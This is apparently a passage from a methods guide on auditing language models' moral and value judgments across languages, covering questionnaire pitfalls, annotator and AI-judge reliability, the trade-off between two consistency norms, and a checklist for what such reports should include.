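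Models can fail more basic checks. *GYROval* (2026) describes research on 56 models and 29 questionnaires that compared ordinary items with reversed ones, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet". In people, scores on the two kinds correlated at −0.69 to −0.82, as one would expect. In models, the correlations were +0.61 to +0.81, so a model that agreed with one kind tended to agree with its opposite too. Answering habits accounted for 81 to 90 percent of the variation in models' answers, compared with 9 to 16 percent in people's.

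The usual reliability check for a questionnaire measures whether answers to related items rise and fall together. They will if a model tends to agree with everything, so the check would miss this problem. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes models that passed this check even though their answers lacked the structure found in people's answers.

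Some researchers consider scalar invariance too strict. *GYROval* notes that a widely used index of human values does not meet it across countries, and that Welzel, who created the index, rejects the requirement. An index can still be useful if it predicts how societies differ in other ways. An easier solution for a model is to compare its decisions in concrete cases. If it scores lower on fairness in Polish but recommends the same payments to Ewa, we learn little about its values from the score.

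### Human and AI judges

When a model answers freely, someone has to decide which verdict the answer expresses. Two annotators working for van Nuenen and Sachdeva agreed on 66 percent of free answers when they chose among five categories, and on 89 percent when they decided only whether the narrator was at fault. In the joint exercise, four Korean reviewers often disagreed, and some changed their labels on a second reading.

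If each language has its own annotator, a model can look worse in one language because that language's annotator is stricter. In one case from the joint exercise, a model gave similar answers in English and French about how to disable copyright protection. The French annotator thought the details were usable, but the English one did not. Having bilingual annotators label some answers in both languages would expose such differences. Vij and colleagues, whose annotators could see the model's name and any automatic label, also suggest hiding both.

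Many researchers use another language model to judge the answers, which is cheaper than using people but adds errors that vary by language. In the joint exercise, the AI judge disagreed with people on 18.9 percent of the Japanese answers and 15 percent of the Telugu ones, but on at most 5 percent of the English ones. In one set of 400 Japanese answers, people found 81 unacceptable and the judge caught only 41 of those, so relying on the judge would have cut the apparent failure rate by about half.

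The judge often accepted answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful advice. In Farsi it also missed many refusals, because it recognized a refusal only at the start of an answer and the models tended to explain themselves before declining. It accepted a ballad about Caleb, who defends his town with illegal ammunition, but rejected the Farsi version, in which a man called Perto does the same.

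Such errors can hide differences as well as create them. Yeom and colleagues found that models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions was 19.8 percentage points lower in Hindi than in English. An AI judge they had considered using would have put the gap at 3.8 points, because it accepted many wrong answers. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) cites a study in which judges gave more lenient ratings in languages with less training data.

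The best-known figure on the subject is an average Fleiss' kappa of about 0.3, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. It comes from *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025), which gave five models, all now old, matching correct answers in up to 25 languages and measured how consistently they accepted them. But kappa can be low when almost every label is the same, because chance alone would then produce high agreement. GPT-3.5 rightly accepted 98 percent of the answers in one task and still had a kappa of only 0.14. The models were inconsistent, but the average kappa makes some of them seem less consistent than they were.

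*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers and found that 15 used judges from only one family of models. Most of the papers compared the judge with people or known answers in at least one language, but some did so only in English, where judges are least likely to fail.

### The same result under two norms

A model's result on the audit depends on which norm the tester applies. Suppose further repetition identifies the ten stories in which the disputed word caused the verdicts to differ. In each, the model calls the outcome fair in English but not "sprawiedliwy" in Polish, and most speakers of each language agree with the verdict in their language. The model fails on all ten stories under cross-language consistency but succeeds in both languages under folk consistency.

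A developer who wanted a better score for cross-language consistency could train the model to give the English answer in Polish on those ten stories. With an invented figure for agreement with Polish speakers, the scores would change like this:

| | Before the training | After the training |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict in English and Polish | 166 of 200 (83%) | 176 of 200 (88%) |
| Polish verdict matches most Polish speakers | 180 of 200 (90%) | 170 of 200 (85%) |

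The training would improve one score by making the model's Polish worse, without changing its views about who broke an agreement or who earned what. A perfect score on the first row is also an unreasonable target, because noise alone would make about 18 verdicts differ.

Replacing the disputed word with a plain description removes the conflict between the norms. If speakers of both languages understand the description the same way and the model still gives incompatible answers, folk consistency does not justify the difference.

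### What to report

A report of such a test should give readers enough information to check each step:

- The exact model version, the dates and the settings, including how much the model actually reasoned. Huang found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning at all in 96.5 percent of answers when set to low effort.
- The language of the question, the answer and any written reasoning, with the share of answers in the wrong language.
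- The full wording of every item in every language, who translated and checked it, and which items began in which language.
- The number of repetitions and rewordings, and the disagreement within each language as well as between them.
- The order of the options, the labels, and the results for each format separately.
- How many items the tester removed because of translation or comprehension problems, and how many answers were refusals or unreadable, for each language.
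- The results with the original word, the plain description and each near-equivalent.
- Who the native speakers and annotators were, where they came from and how often they agreed.
- How often any AI judge disagreed with people in each language, and in which direction.
- The size and direction of the remaining difference, its margin of error, and the norm by which the tester calls it a failure.
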